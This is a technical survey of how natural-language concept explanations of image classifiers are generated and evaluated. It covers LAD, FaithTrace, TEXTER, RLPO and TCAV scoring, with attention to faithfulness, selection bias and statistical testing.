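# Evaluating Generated Natural-Language Concepts That Explain Image Classifiers: Faithfulness, Diversity and Novelty

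## What these explanations are and what they are scored on

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes. A concept-based explanation of a classifier is a short list of phrases naming the visible things that led it to its answer. Each phrase, called a *concept*, names a part, a texture, a colour, a setting or an action. At first people had to think up the concepts themselves, but language models and image generators can now propose them. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) presents one such system, which returned "stripes", "running" and "mud" for the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, an older and much-studied classifier.

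"Stripes" is a correct explanation of the classifier only if striped texture raises the score for "zebra". It isn't enough that zebras have stripes, because a network could in principle reach the same answer from the outline of the mane or from dry grass. "Mud" seems irrelevant but could be correct if the training photographs showed zebras on bare ground often enough. "Running" is harder to test because the images that the system generated under that word show trees, so anyone testing it must first decide whether it refers to a gait or to a line of trees.

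### The classifier, CLIP and the image generator

Most tests in this field split the classifier into two parts. An *encoder* f turns the image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector z = f(x). A *head* g turns the feature vector into *logits* y = g(z), one raw score per class. The softmax formula then converts logits into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(y_c) divided by the sum of exp(y_j) over all classes j, so it depends on every class's logit. For example, if a concept raises the "zebra" logit by 1 and the logit of its main rival, "horse", by 2, the probability of "zebra" falls even though its logit rises. Whether the concept counts as a reason for "zebra" therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses the logit or the probability.

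The cut also separates the question of whether the encoder represents a concept from whether the head uses it. In many networks the head is linear, so that y_c = w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is a vector of weights for class c and b_c is a constant. If some direction v in feature space stands for mud, moving the features a small distance ε along v changes the zebra logit by ε(w_zebra · v). That product can be zero even when a probe could accurately detect mud from the features, in which case the head gives mud no weight in the zebra logit. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) treats detecting a concept and measuring its effect on the class score as separate problems. Evaluators can also cut the network earlier, at any inner layer. The part after the cut is then no longer linear, so the effect of v can differ between images.

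An ordinary classifier contains no language beyond its class names, so something else, usually CLIP, has to connect phrases to images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one) of the N true pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. CLIP can then score how well any phrase fits any image, but the classifier under study plays no part in computing that score.

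Text-to-image generators work in the other direction, from a phrase to new pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the family that Stable Diffusion belongs to. These generators form an image by removing noise in many small steps within another network's compressed space, and the text steers each step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Taparia and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1-5 to draw their concepts. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) points out that Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's own text encoder, so the generator and CLIP are not independent. If an evaluator generates images for "running" and then uses CLIP to check that they fit the word, both steps rely on the same encoding of the word.

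### Captions and explanations

An explanation has to identify what in the image affected the classifier's output, while a caption only has to describe the image. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) made an early version of this distinction using a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird. The caption "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is accurate, but it fits a Laysan albatross equally well. A definition of the species, on the other hand, may list features that the photograph does not show. They asked for text that is true of the image and also distinguishes the class, for example by mentioning the grebe's red eye.

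That is still weaker than what an evaluator of classifiers needs, as Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model arrives at its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output, and built the second kind. A red eye can justify the label "western grebe" to a birdwatcher even if the network never used eye color.

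Captions get mistaken for explanations mostly because of how systems choose phrases. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, argue that ranking phrases by CLIP similarity favours visible content whether or not it drives the prediction. For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, two earlier methods that rely on CLIP similarity returned "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". The photograph does show seeds, but these phrases would fit many other birds. Yamauchi and colleagues ranked phrases by their estimated effect on the class logit and got "orange mottled plumage". The same method returned "glass aquarium" for a goldfish and "wetland habitat" for a jay that the classifier had mistaken for a little blue heron. The scores that favour these answers use the same influence estimate that selected them,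 so they are weak confirmation. The heron example has some independent support, because most training photographs of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands.

### One image or a class, an existing classifier or a new one

"Mud" can explain why one photograph was labelled "zebra", or it can name something that matters for zebras in general. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls the first kind of explanation local, because it considers the model's behaviour only near one input, and the second global, with explanations of subgroups of the data in between. Evidence for one kind does not carry over to the other. If the mud direction raises the zebra logit in 60 of 100 zebra photographs, "mud" is a fair explanation for the class but is false for the other 40 photographs. The TCAV score is a share of this kind, so it describes the class, while the brambling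 and heron phrases are claims about single images.

Another way to get named reasons is to build the names into the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of human-chosen concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concept values alone, so a user can change a value by hand and see how the class prediction changes. For 200 bird species they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The effect on accuracy varied with the task. On birds, their best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for a standard network, but on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the bottleneck did slightly better than the standard network.

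Such a model does not help someone who must explain a classifier already in use. As Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) write in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, after the retraining "the explained model is no longer the deployed one". The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained classifier as it is and looks for concepts inside it. However, the network may never have learned the concept in question. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict the bird attributes from a standard network with linear probes, the error was 9.3%, about three times that of the best bottleneck.

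The bottleneck also does not guarantee that the explanation can be trusted. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in it, so a value labelled "wing colour" need not come from the wing. More recent work tests these models much as it would test any other. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures accuracy after removing the top-ranked concepts, and separately after keeping only those concepts, and compares each result with that for the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The rest of the discussion concerns post-hoc explanation unless it says otherwise.

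### Five properties

The most important distinction, between faithfulness and plausibility, comes from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) applies both definitions to image classifiers. "Glass aquarium" may be a faithful explanation for the label "goldfish", even though it will sound like a mistake to many readers. "Orange scales" would sound right even if the network responded only to the tank. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation more dangerous than a faithful but implausible one. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will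 reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. The danger is greater with generated phrases because a language model can write fluent, sensible reasons for "zebra" from the class name alone, without access to the classifier.

The other three properties require comparing a concept with something else. *Diversity* is how much the concepts in a set differ from each other, or how much the images that represent one concept differ. *Redundancy* is repetition within the set. "Striped coat", "black and white bands" and "zebra pattern" may all be faithful, but a reader who has the first learns almost nothing from the other two. ("Zebra pattern" also gives away the class name. Akash and colleagues filter out such phrases, along with near-duplicates, before testing.) A set can be diverse without being faithful. "Chandelier", "trumpet"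 and "snow" are very different from each other, but they presumably have nothing to do with how the classifier recognises zebras. Concepts that name different things can also be redundant. If "tall grass" and "acacia trees" nearly always appear together in the training photographs, the network may respond to them as one.

*Novelty* is distance from a reference, which must be stated for the term to mean anything. If the reference is the class's own photographs, a cropped patch of zebra hide is not novel, though it may be a faithful concept. Mud is further from those photographs and would score higher, but it would score low if the reference were a vocabulary that already lists "mud" or the expectations of a safari guide.

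### Why faithfulness has no answer key

Diversity and novelty can be computed once the evaluator has chosen a distance. Faithfulness is harder to measure because it concerns what happens inside the network, and an ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation to check against. Anyone with access can read every weight, but the weights describe a long series of arithmetic operations on unnamed quantities, and more than one verbal summary may fit them.

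Human judgment cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that someone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Reference explanations written by people have the same problem. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers that take images together with text, notes that where the classifier reasons differently from people, a faithful explanation will match the human-written one less well and score lower. Even if explanations help users make better decisions, that is weak evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to spot the model's errors even though every explanation was false.

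The remaining option is to test consequences that a faithful explanation should have, and each such test adds an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the methods they surveyed. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This justifies using a *surrogate*, a simple function meant to reproduce the classifier's output from the explanation. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so two nearly identical zebra photographs with the same label should receive the same concepts. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, and this one fails easily. If the stripes and the mane are each enough for the classifier to recognize a zebra, removing either one changes little, and a removal test will make it look as if neither matters.

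Tests built on different assumptions can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures applied to explanations that score or select input features. Two of the three transfer directly to concepts. Let s(x) be the probability of the predicted class. *Sufficiency* is s(x) minus the probability when only the explanation's content remains, and lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is s(x) minus the probability after that content has gone, and higher is better. Take invented numbers for a zebra photograph with s(x) = 0.95:

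| Concept | Probability with only this concept | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Mud | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Stripes score higher on the first measure and mud scores higher on the second, even though both measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an underspecified requirement, and that whoever chooses a test has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. For instance, a developer who suspects that the classifier depends on backgrounds has good reason to care more about what happens when the mud is removed.

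A test can also be unreliable because it gives different results when repeated. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the standards of psychological testing, where a measure is normally unacceptable if its results on repeated tests correlate at less than 0.9. They worked mainly on language models and rejected four measures as unreliable, including one of faithfulness and one that uses a language model to grade how understandable a concept is.

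The tests still have value despite these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation simpler than the model can be strictly faithful, and they propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which masks image regions and records how the response to a concept changes, similarly found that faithfulness depended strongly on the concept, and it recommends auditing concepts one at a time. A good average score for a system is therefore weak evidence that a particular concept, such as "mud", is faithful.

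### The order of work

An evaluator first checks where the phrases come from and what the *concept bank*, the list of candidates, leaves out. The evaluator then tests each phrase's influence on the classifier itself, preferably by more than one method, and must run the same tests on *control concepts*, random or irrelevant phrases that show what score chance alone produces. Only the phrases that beat the controls are measured for diversity, redundancy and novelty, because an irrelevant list such as "chandelier, trumpet, snow" would score very well on those measures. Readers judge the phrases last, because if they went first they would probably strike out "glass aquarium" and keep "orange scales" before either had been tested on the classifier.

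## How the concepts are generated and selected

A system that explains a classifier in words has to get candidate phrases and then choose which ones to show. An evaluator needs to know which phrases each step favors and whether the step uses the classifier. Current systems prompt a language model and filter its answers, pick phrases from a bank by CLIP similarity, or train an image generator to produce images that the classifier responds to. Several combine these approaches.

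### Prompting a language model and filtering the answers

The simplest approach starts from the class name. In Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), Akash and colleagues build a vocabulary for each class by prompting gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, for exactly 25 visible attributes, such as parts, textures, shapes, settings or actions. The prompt limits each phrase to two or three lowercase words and excludes the class name, its synonyms and general words such as "object".

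A rule-based filter then drops phrases of the wrong length, filler words, exact repeats and phrases that share a word with the class name. The last rule allows partial overlap if the phrase contains a word from a list of visual attributes, which covers colours, materials, body parts and environments. Without this exception, a class like "black swan" would lose "black feathers", which could easily be what the classifier uses.

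The second filter uses CLIP to encode each remaining phrase as a text vector t_i and up to 100 photographs of the class as image vectors, which it averages into one vector μ. It ranks the phrases by the cosine similarity of t_i to μ, then goes down the ranking, accepting a phrase only if its similarity to every phrase already accepted is below 0.80. The whole procedure repeats until it has 25 phrases, for at most ten rounds. If a class is still short, up to five more rounds run without the CLIP filter so that every class reaches 25.

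The ranking has no minimum score, so it doesn't remove phrases that fit the photographs badly. It mainly determines which of two near-duplicates is kept and which phrases are selected in the last round. In the published pseudocode, the CLIP filter receives only the current round's candidates, so a paraphrase of a phrase from an earlier round could get through. In the five extra rounds, no step removes paraphrases. The vocabulary can therefore still be redundant after filtering, probably most often for classes where the language model ran out of new phrases early.

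FaithTrace, the method Yamauchi and colleagues used to obtain "orange mottled plumage" for the brambling, uses a larger bank and builds a new one for each image. GPT-3.5-turbo generates 100 phrases from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, generates another 30 from the class name and the photograph. Each call adds about ten phrases of one to three words, and the prompt lists the phrases found so far to discourage repetition. The prompt also contains a worked example for a lemur, which includes "trees" and "forest" as well as "long tail" and "gray fur". Including settings is sensible, because a prompt that asked only for body parts would probably never have added "glass aquarium" to the goldfish bank.

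FaithTrace filters its concept bank less strictly than LAD does. Post-processing removes duplicates and phrases that merely repeat the class name, but it does not use CLIP to detect paraphrases or check that a phrase names something visible. As a result, the bank contained "distinctive chirping sound" for the bee eater, a bird, and "distinctive ribbit sound" for the American bullfrog, although an image classifier cannot use sounds.

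Both models that fill this bank also receive the classifier's prediction in advance. The vision-language model gets the photograph, the predicted class and a request for features that identify the image as that class. If the classifier has mistaken a jay for a little blue heron, the model is asked for heron features in a photograph of a jay, which will tend to produce phrases that make the error sound reasonable.

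Prompting and filtering therefore select phrases that a language model associates with the class and, in LAD's case, that are distinct from each other according to CLIP. These steps use at most the classifier's predicted label, so the selected phrases may not raise its score for the class. Yamauchi and colleagues drew phrases at random from their banks and estimated each phrase's influence by moving the image's features slightly towards the phrase and recording the change in the class logit. Across five classifiers, between 62% and 86% of the phrases had a negative estimated influence. Some of those negative values may be errors, because the estimate depends on a learned link between the classifier and CLIP. Still, an evaluator should treat a bank as a list of hypotheses, as LAD does by fitting its 25 phrases to the classifier's activations before reporting any.

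### Choosing phrases by CLIP similarity

To choose from a bank by similarity, a system must first connect the classifier's features to text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a single linear layer does this surprisingly well. They ran photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, through both the classifier's encoder f and CLIP's image encoder E. They then chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

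‖W f(x) + b − E(x)‖²

over the training images. After this one round of training, W f(x) + b lies in CLIP's space, where its cosine similarity to any phrase is easy to compute. A new phrase needs no example images and no further training.

Moayeri and colleagues used these similarities mostly to describe data. Among the ImageNet classes, American lobster ranked high for "red food", and within that class the images that fit the phrase least showed uncooked lobsters. They also sorted images into categories the classifier had never learned, searched large collections with text, and built a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. All of these tasks need an accurate description of the image, so similarity is a suitable criterion for them.

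They also tried the reverse direction, which comes closer to explaining a decision. They took the weight vectors of the classification head from three ImageNet classifiers, mapped them into CLIP's space and used GPT-2 to turn each into a caption. People judged that the caption described the right class in over 92% of cases. These vectors determine the logits, but the judges compared the captions only with the class, so the experiment measured plausibility and did not show which features the classifier relies on.

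Later researchers turned Text-To-Concept into an explanation method by ranking a bank of phrases by their similarity to each image and returning the top ones. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives examples of this method failing. The top phrase for a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat" was "cushions", and the top three for one labelled "person" were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel".

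Such results are unsurprising given how phrases are scored. The score of a phrase t for an image x is the cosine similarity between W f(x) + b and the text vector of t, which depends on the encoder but not the head. Replacing the head with one that gave cats no weight would leave every phrase's score unchanged. W and b are also trained without the head. Training preserves features that help predict CLIP's image vector, even if the head ignores them, and can lose features that the head weights heavily if they don't help with that prediction. Phrases for things that are prominent in the image therefore tend to score highest. The method will often be right when the cause of the decision is also prominent, but the score doesn't show when that is the case.

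Yamauchi and colleagues tried to fix this by removing the irrelevant content before using CLIP. Their method, TEXTER, uses integrated gradients to find the units of the feature vector that contribute most to the class. This technique adds up the gradient of the class logit along a path from an all-zero feature vector to the actual one. TEXTER keeps the six highest-scoring units and generates a synthetic "concept image", adjusting it over 512 steps until those units respond strongly. It runs crops of this image through the classifier's encoder and the same kind of linear layer as before, and returns the phrases with the highest CLIP similarity. For the cat on the cushions, it returned "whisker spots".

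In transformers, a newer type of network, a single unit often mixes several features. With the plain version of TEXTER, a vision transformer (ViT) gave only 11% of the concept images the same label as the original photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore added a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the feature vector as a list eight times as long in which only a tenth of the entries can be active. Choosing units from that list raised the share to 99%. On older convolutional networks, the autoencoder lowered the share, from 92% to 83% for ResNet-50 and from 79% to 48% for a self-supervised version of the same network.

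A high share is a minimum requirement, because the method builds each concept image to excite the units that raise the class's logit. It indicates that those units are enough to produce the label, but not that the phrase correctly names what they respond to. In the last step, TEXTER selects the phrase with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept image. That image shows what the units respond to in general, which may include things that are missing from the photograph. For one bullfrog photograph, TEXTER returned "croaking near water" although the photograph doesn't clearly show water.

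One clear advantage of TEXTER over Text-To-Concept is that the user can choose which class to explain. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae" for "stick insect" and "slithering through vegetation" for "water snake". Text-To-Concept can give only one list for both classes, because its formula does not include the class.

### Training an image generator against the classifier

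Taparia and colleagues use the classifier's response to guide the search for concepts. Their method, reinforcement learning-based preference optimization (RLPO), has three parts: the classifier under test, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a small "agent" network that learns which prompt to try next.

The search begins with 20 seed prompts for the class. To generate these, Taparia and colleagues cut the class's photographs into patches and ask BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, seven questions about each patch. The questions cover the pattern, colours, background colour, background contents, primary and secondary textures, and shape. After removing repeats and common words, they use CLIP to drop words that are more than 95% similar to another, rank the rest by how well they fit the class's photographs, and keep the top 20. The method thus starts with its own prompt-and-filter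 stage, and the search never tries words ranked below the top 20.

Each step of the search then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes the preferred images from the previous step as its input and picks one of the 20 seeds.
2. Stable Diffusion draws ten images for that seed, and the system divides them into two groups of five.
3. The system learns a direction from each group's images and computes its TCAV score, the share of the class's photographs in which that direction raises the logit.
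4. If the higher of the two scores is 0.7 or less, the system updates the generator to favour images like those in the higher-scoring group. If the score is above 0.7, it leaves the generator alone.
5. The agent receives a reward equal to ξ times the higher score. The factor ξ starts at 0.1, grows with each update, and becomes 1 once a group passes the threshold.
6. The agent revises its estimate of how much reward each seed will bring in the long run. It moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next step.

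The update in step 4 adapts a technique for training generators on human preferences, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. Here the system uses the TCAV score instead of a person's choice. To reduce the computation for each update, it uses low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights w and adds the product of two thin matrices, a and b. The new weights are w + λab, where λ sets the size of the step. Because the product has rank 8, the system learns far fewer numbers than the generator contains and needs only a few images for each update.

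The threshold of 0.7 is meant to stop the generator before it draws the class itself. Taparia and colleagues show why this is needed with the seed "zoo" and the class "tiger". The first image was a zoo scene, which the classifier labelled "oxcart". After ten steps the picture looked more like an animal, after twenty it had more stripes, after thirty it had a tiger's colours, and eventually it showed a tiger. A picture of a tiger would presumably score very well, but it would explain nothing. Stopping earlier should give images of something more general, such as stripes, but the researchers cannot yet set the threshold to reach a particular level of abstraction. They also don't apply it strictly. In another experiment on the tiger class, the three most important seeds had TCAV scores of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.62, all below the threshold for a finished concept.

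RLPO's final concepts are sets of images, and the seed word is only a label for them. The label can become wrong as the generator changes. For example, the generator produced trees for "running", and most of the images in the "zoo" sequence would be better described as striped animals. In a test on a classifier of hair colour, the images for "male face" turned into men with long blond hair. Anyone who read only the label would conclude that the classifier associates male faces with blond hair, but it is much more likely to be responding to the hair in the images. To report RLPO's results in words, someone has to look at the images and name them again, and the new name also has to be checked.

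The evidence for using a learning agent is limited. With the generator updates switched off, Taparia and colleagues measured how evenly the search spread its choices over the 20 seeds. The agent's choices had an entropy of 2.80, compared with 2.40, 1.95 and 1.85 for three versions of a simpler strategy that mixes random choices with repeats of the best seed so far. Two other measures of evenness gave the same order. However, choosing seeds uniformly at random would do best on all three measures, so the result shows that the agent searches widely but not that it finds better concepts. In a more relevant comparison, they trained the generator on every seed in turn for the same total time, and the "stripes" images looked worse than with the agent, but this judgment is based on only one set of pictures.

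Two further experiments tested the choice of seeds and the use of the TCAV score. When the researchers used strings of random characters as seeds, the search took very long and mostly produced random images, so the method depends heavily on the choice of seeds. They also replaced the TCAV score with ratings from eight computer science students, and then with ratings from GPT-4o. Neither the students nor GPT-4o could see the classifier's activations, so they could only rate how well the pictures suited the class. Such ratings would select for plausibility, and Taparia and colleagues conclude that only the TCAV version gives explanations specific to the model.

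### Why the selection score cannot serve as evidence

RLPO selects concepts for a high TCAV score, FaithTrace for a high influence score, and Text-To-Concept for similarity to the photograph. Because a selected concept will score well on the criterion used to select it, an evaluator should not count that score as independent evidence.

The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a system scores 130 phrases that have no real effect on the classifier, and the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring phrase will score about 2.6 standard deviations above zero on average. A reader who sees only that phrase and its score can't tell that the score is due to chance.

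Comparing methods by influence score favors FaithTrace, because it always returns the phrase with the highest score in the bank. No other method choosing from the same bank could have scored higher. On the classifier ResNet-18, the average influence score of the top phrase was 0.161 for FaithTrace, 0.062 for TEXTER and 0.024 for Text-To-Concept. Yamauchi and colleagues also report results for larger movements of the features. These results use the same direction for each phrase and the same link to CLIP, so a fault in the link would affect both them and the influence scores.

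The TEXTER experiments show how much the choice of yardstick matters. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well each method's phrases matched TEXTER's concept images, and then how well they matched the original photographs. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in CLIP similarity, were:

| How the phrases were chosen | Match with concept images | Match with original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the bank | 0.2306 | 0.3079 |
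| Text-To-Concept | 0.2309 | 0.3174 |
| TEXTER | 0.2376 | 0.3108 |

Each method outscores the others when its phrases are compared with the kind of image it used for selection. The differences from random choice are also small, perhaps partly because the text CLIP compared with the images always included the class name. Neither column shows which phrases drive the classifier, and Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind do not test causal influence.

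Another test locates the image region that matches each phrase, adds or removes that region, and records the classifier's score for the class. When the regions were added step by step to a blank image, ResNet-50's average score was 0.490 for TEXTER's phrases, 0.482 for random phrases and 0.481 for Text-To-Concept's. TEXTER's advantage is small, but it is better evidence than a win in either column of the table because TEXTER had not used this test for selection.

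For RLPO, recomputing the TCAV score with newly generated images and photographs that the search never used would remove the effect of chance in which images were sampled. However, RLPO's updates may also have taught the generator to exploit weaknesses in the TCAV score itself, so an evaluator also needs a different kind of test, such as changing the photographs and observing the classifier's output.

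### What none of these methods can supply

A selection step can only choose among the candidates it receives. In LAD, every phrase must have two or three words made of letters and hyphens. "Mud" and "stripes" would fail because they are single words, "muddy ground" could pass, and no phrase could include the digits of a date stamp such as "2019". A more serious limit is that language models list features of the class, while a classifier may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data. If one photographer's watermark appeared on many of the zebra pictures, the classifier could rely on it, but a language model given only the word "zebra" would have no reason to suggest it. A better language model would give a fuller list but would have no more information about the classifier. A vision-language model that receives the photograph could mention the watermark, but FaithTrace prompts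 the model for features that help to identify the animal.

FaithTrace's results roughly indicate how often a bank fails completely. The method returns the highest-scoring of 130 phrases. For 0.7% to 4.2% of images, depending on the classifier, that phrase had a negative score, which means every phrase in the bank did. The true rate of missing cues is probably higher, because a bank that lacks the real cue may still contain a phrase with a slightly positive score, which the system will return without warning.

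Some cues have no short name. Taparia and colleagues give the example of a dart board, which is obvious in a picture but takes a long sentence to describe as concentric circles in alternating colours. This is one of their reasons for presenting concepts as images, and RLPO's images can move beyond the original seed. But the version of Stable Diffusion they used had its final training on pictures selected for their visual appeal, so it may be poor at drawing x-rays or camera faults. They acknowledge that its training data can bias the concepts and limit what it can draw accurately.

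Their paper also contains a proof that a generator covers at least as many of the classifier's concepts as human guesses or image patches do. The proof assumes that the generator can produce every concept that people propose and every concept found in the photographs. The conclusion follows easily, but the proof doesn't show whether the assumption holds for a given generator, which is what an evaluator would want to know.

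Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that if all the similarities are low, or if the ranking is unstable, the phrase bank may not cover the image well and probably needs more phrases. This check can reveal a bank written for the wrong kind of image, such as a bank of animal features applied to medical scans. It would not reveal the missing watermark, because a bank whose phrases fit the zebra photograph would still produce high and stable similarities.

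## Testing a concept as a direction inside the classifier

An evaluator can test a phrase from a concept bank by representing the concept as a direction in feature space, moving the features of real photographs slightly along it, and checking whether the class logit rises. This requires access to the network's internal values and gradients, but no retraining or photo editing. The direction can come from example images, as in the TCAV score, or from the phrase itself, as in FaithTrace.

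### From example images to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the TCAV score in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test "stripes" as a reason for "zebra", the evaluator picks a layer of the network. As before, f(x) is the feature vector of image x, here taken at that layer, and g_c turns it into the logit of class c. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images.
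2. Compute f(x) for every image and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. This gives a weight vector β and a constant a such that β · f(x) + a is positive for most concept images and negative for most random ones.
3. Divide β by its length to get v, the concept activation vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept images.
4. For each photograph x of the class, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g_c(f(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the class logit changes as the features move along v.
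5. Divide the number of photographs with S(x) > 0 by the number of photographs of the class.

The set of images for each concept can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 images per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts. This agreed with an earlier finding that a picture synthesised to activate a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

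The derivative measures how the logit would change if the concept were more present, so it can be positive for a concept absent from the photograph. For example, a photograph of a zebra on dry grass may well have a positive derivative for mud. A high score for "mud" therefore supports the claim that mud would raise the zebra logit, but whether the zebra photographs contain mud still has to be checked separately.

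### Why the score often cannot rank concepts

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, as Kim and colleagues point out. For example, if a concept's derivatives are +0.01 on all ten photographs in a set, its score is 1.0. If another concept's derivatives are +3 on nine of those photographs and −0.1 on the tenth, its score is 0.9. The first concept ranks higher even though it barely affects the logit.

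Averaging the derivatives avoids this. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based tools, defines a magnitude score as the mean of S(x) over the images the network assigns to the class. In the example, the means are 0.01 and 2.69, which reverses the ranking. However, a few extreme photographs can dominate the mean, and its scale changes from layer to layer. It makes sense to report both numbers and to compare means only within one layer, using vectors of length one.

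The loss of information matters in practice. Taparia and colleagues compared ten concepts from RLPO and three earlier methods, and all ten had a TCAV score of 1.0. We can't tell from these scores whether any method finds more influential concepts than the others.

At the end of a network, the score becomes even coarser. If only linear operations separate the chosen layer from the logits, the gradient of the class logit is the same for every photograph. S(x) is then a fixed number, and the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. For example, Taparia and colleagues computed the score for "dots" five times at the last block of ResNet-50, which is followed only by an average and a linear layer. They reported a mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.54. Three scores of 1 and two of 0 would give almost exactly those figures. The direction most likely reversed its effect between runs, although the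 mean of 0.60 looks like a moderate influence.

Taparia and colleagues also used a layer of this kind for InceptionV3, ViT and Swin, three of the four image classifiers on which they ran RLPO. For these three, any other threshold between 0 and 1 would accept the same images as RLPO's threshold of 0.7.

### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of images yield a direction, even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In GoogleNet, this test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" had scored high for "zebra" at one middle layer.

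The test is easy to pass. If the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.009 and the p-value is below 0.001, although the concept raises the logit in barely more than half of the photographs. A more serious problem is that all 500 runs use the same concept images. Even thirty unrelated photographs have an average feature vector that differs somewhat from that of random images in general. The direction towards it will be much the same in every run, so the scores may be consistent and a meaningless concept may pass.

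A stricter version of the test also compares the real concept with many random concepts, each built from the same number of randomly drawn images. The evaluator checks whether the real concept's scores fall outside the range of the random concepts' scores. The random scores that Taparia and colleagues list beside their concept scores don't serve this purpose, because each pair adds up to 1, as it would if the random direction were the concept direction reversed.

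Someone who tests 25 generated phrases at the 5% level should expect about one false positive even if none of the phrases has any effect. Kim and colleagues account for multiple tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. They correct for two hypotheses, but testing 25 phrases would require a threshold of 0.2% per phrase.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the choice of random images affects the result. They proved that, for a fixed set of concept images and under mild assumptions, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of S(x) for a single photograph falls at the same rate. In experiments with N between 10 and 300, however, the variance of the TCAV score either stayed level from the start or levelled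 off after a short decline.

Their explanation, offered as an intuition, is that some photographs have derivatives so close to zero that a tiny change in v flips the sign, and the score counts each flip in full. The resulting noise was modest in their ResNet-50 tests with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures. The curves they fitted level off at variances of 0.0013 and 0.0006, depending on the layer, or standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.02. That is enough to obscure the difference between scores of 0.80 and 0.84, but not between 0.9 and 0.5.

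Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs, each with a separate, moderately sized set of random images, because the variance should be inversely proportional to the number of runs. Someone who needs the direction itself, for example to remove a bias from the network, should instead use more random images in each run. Neither approach corrects for a badly chosen set of concept images, because every run uses the same set.

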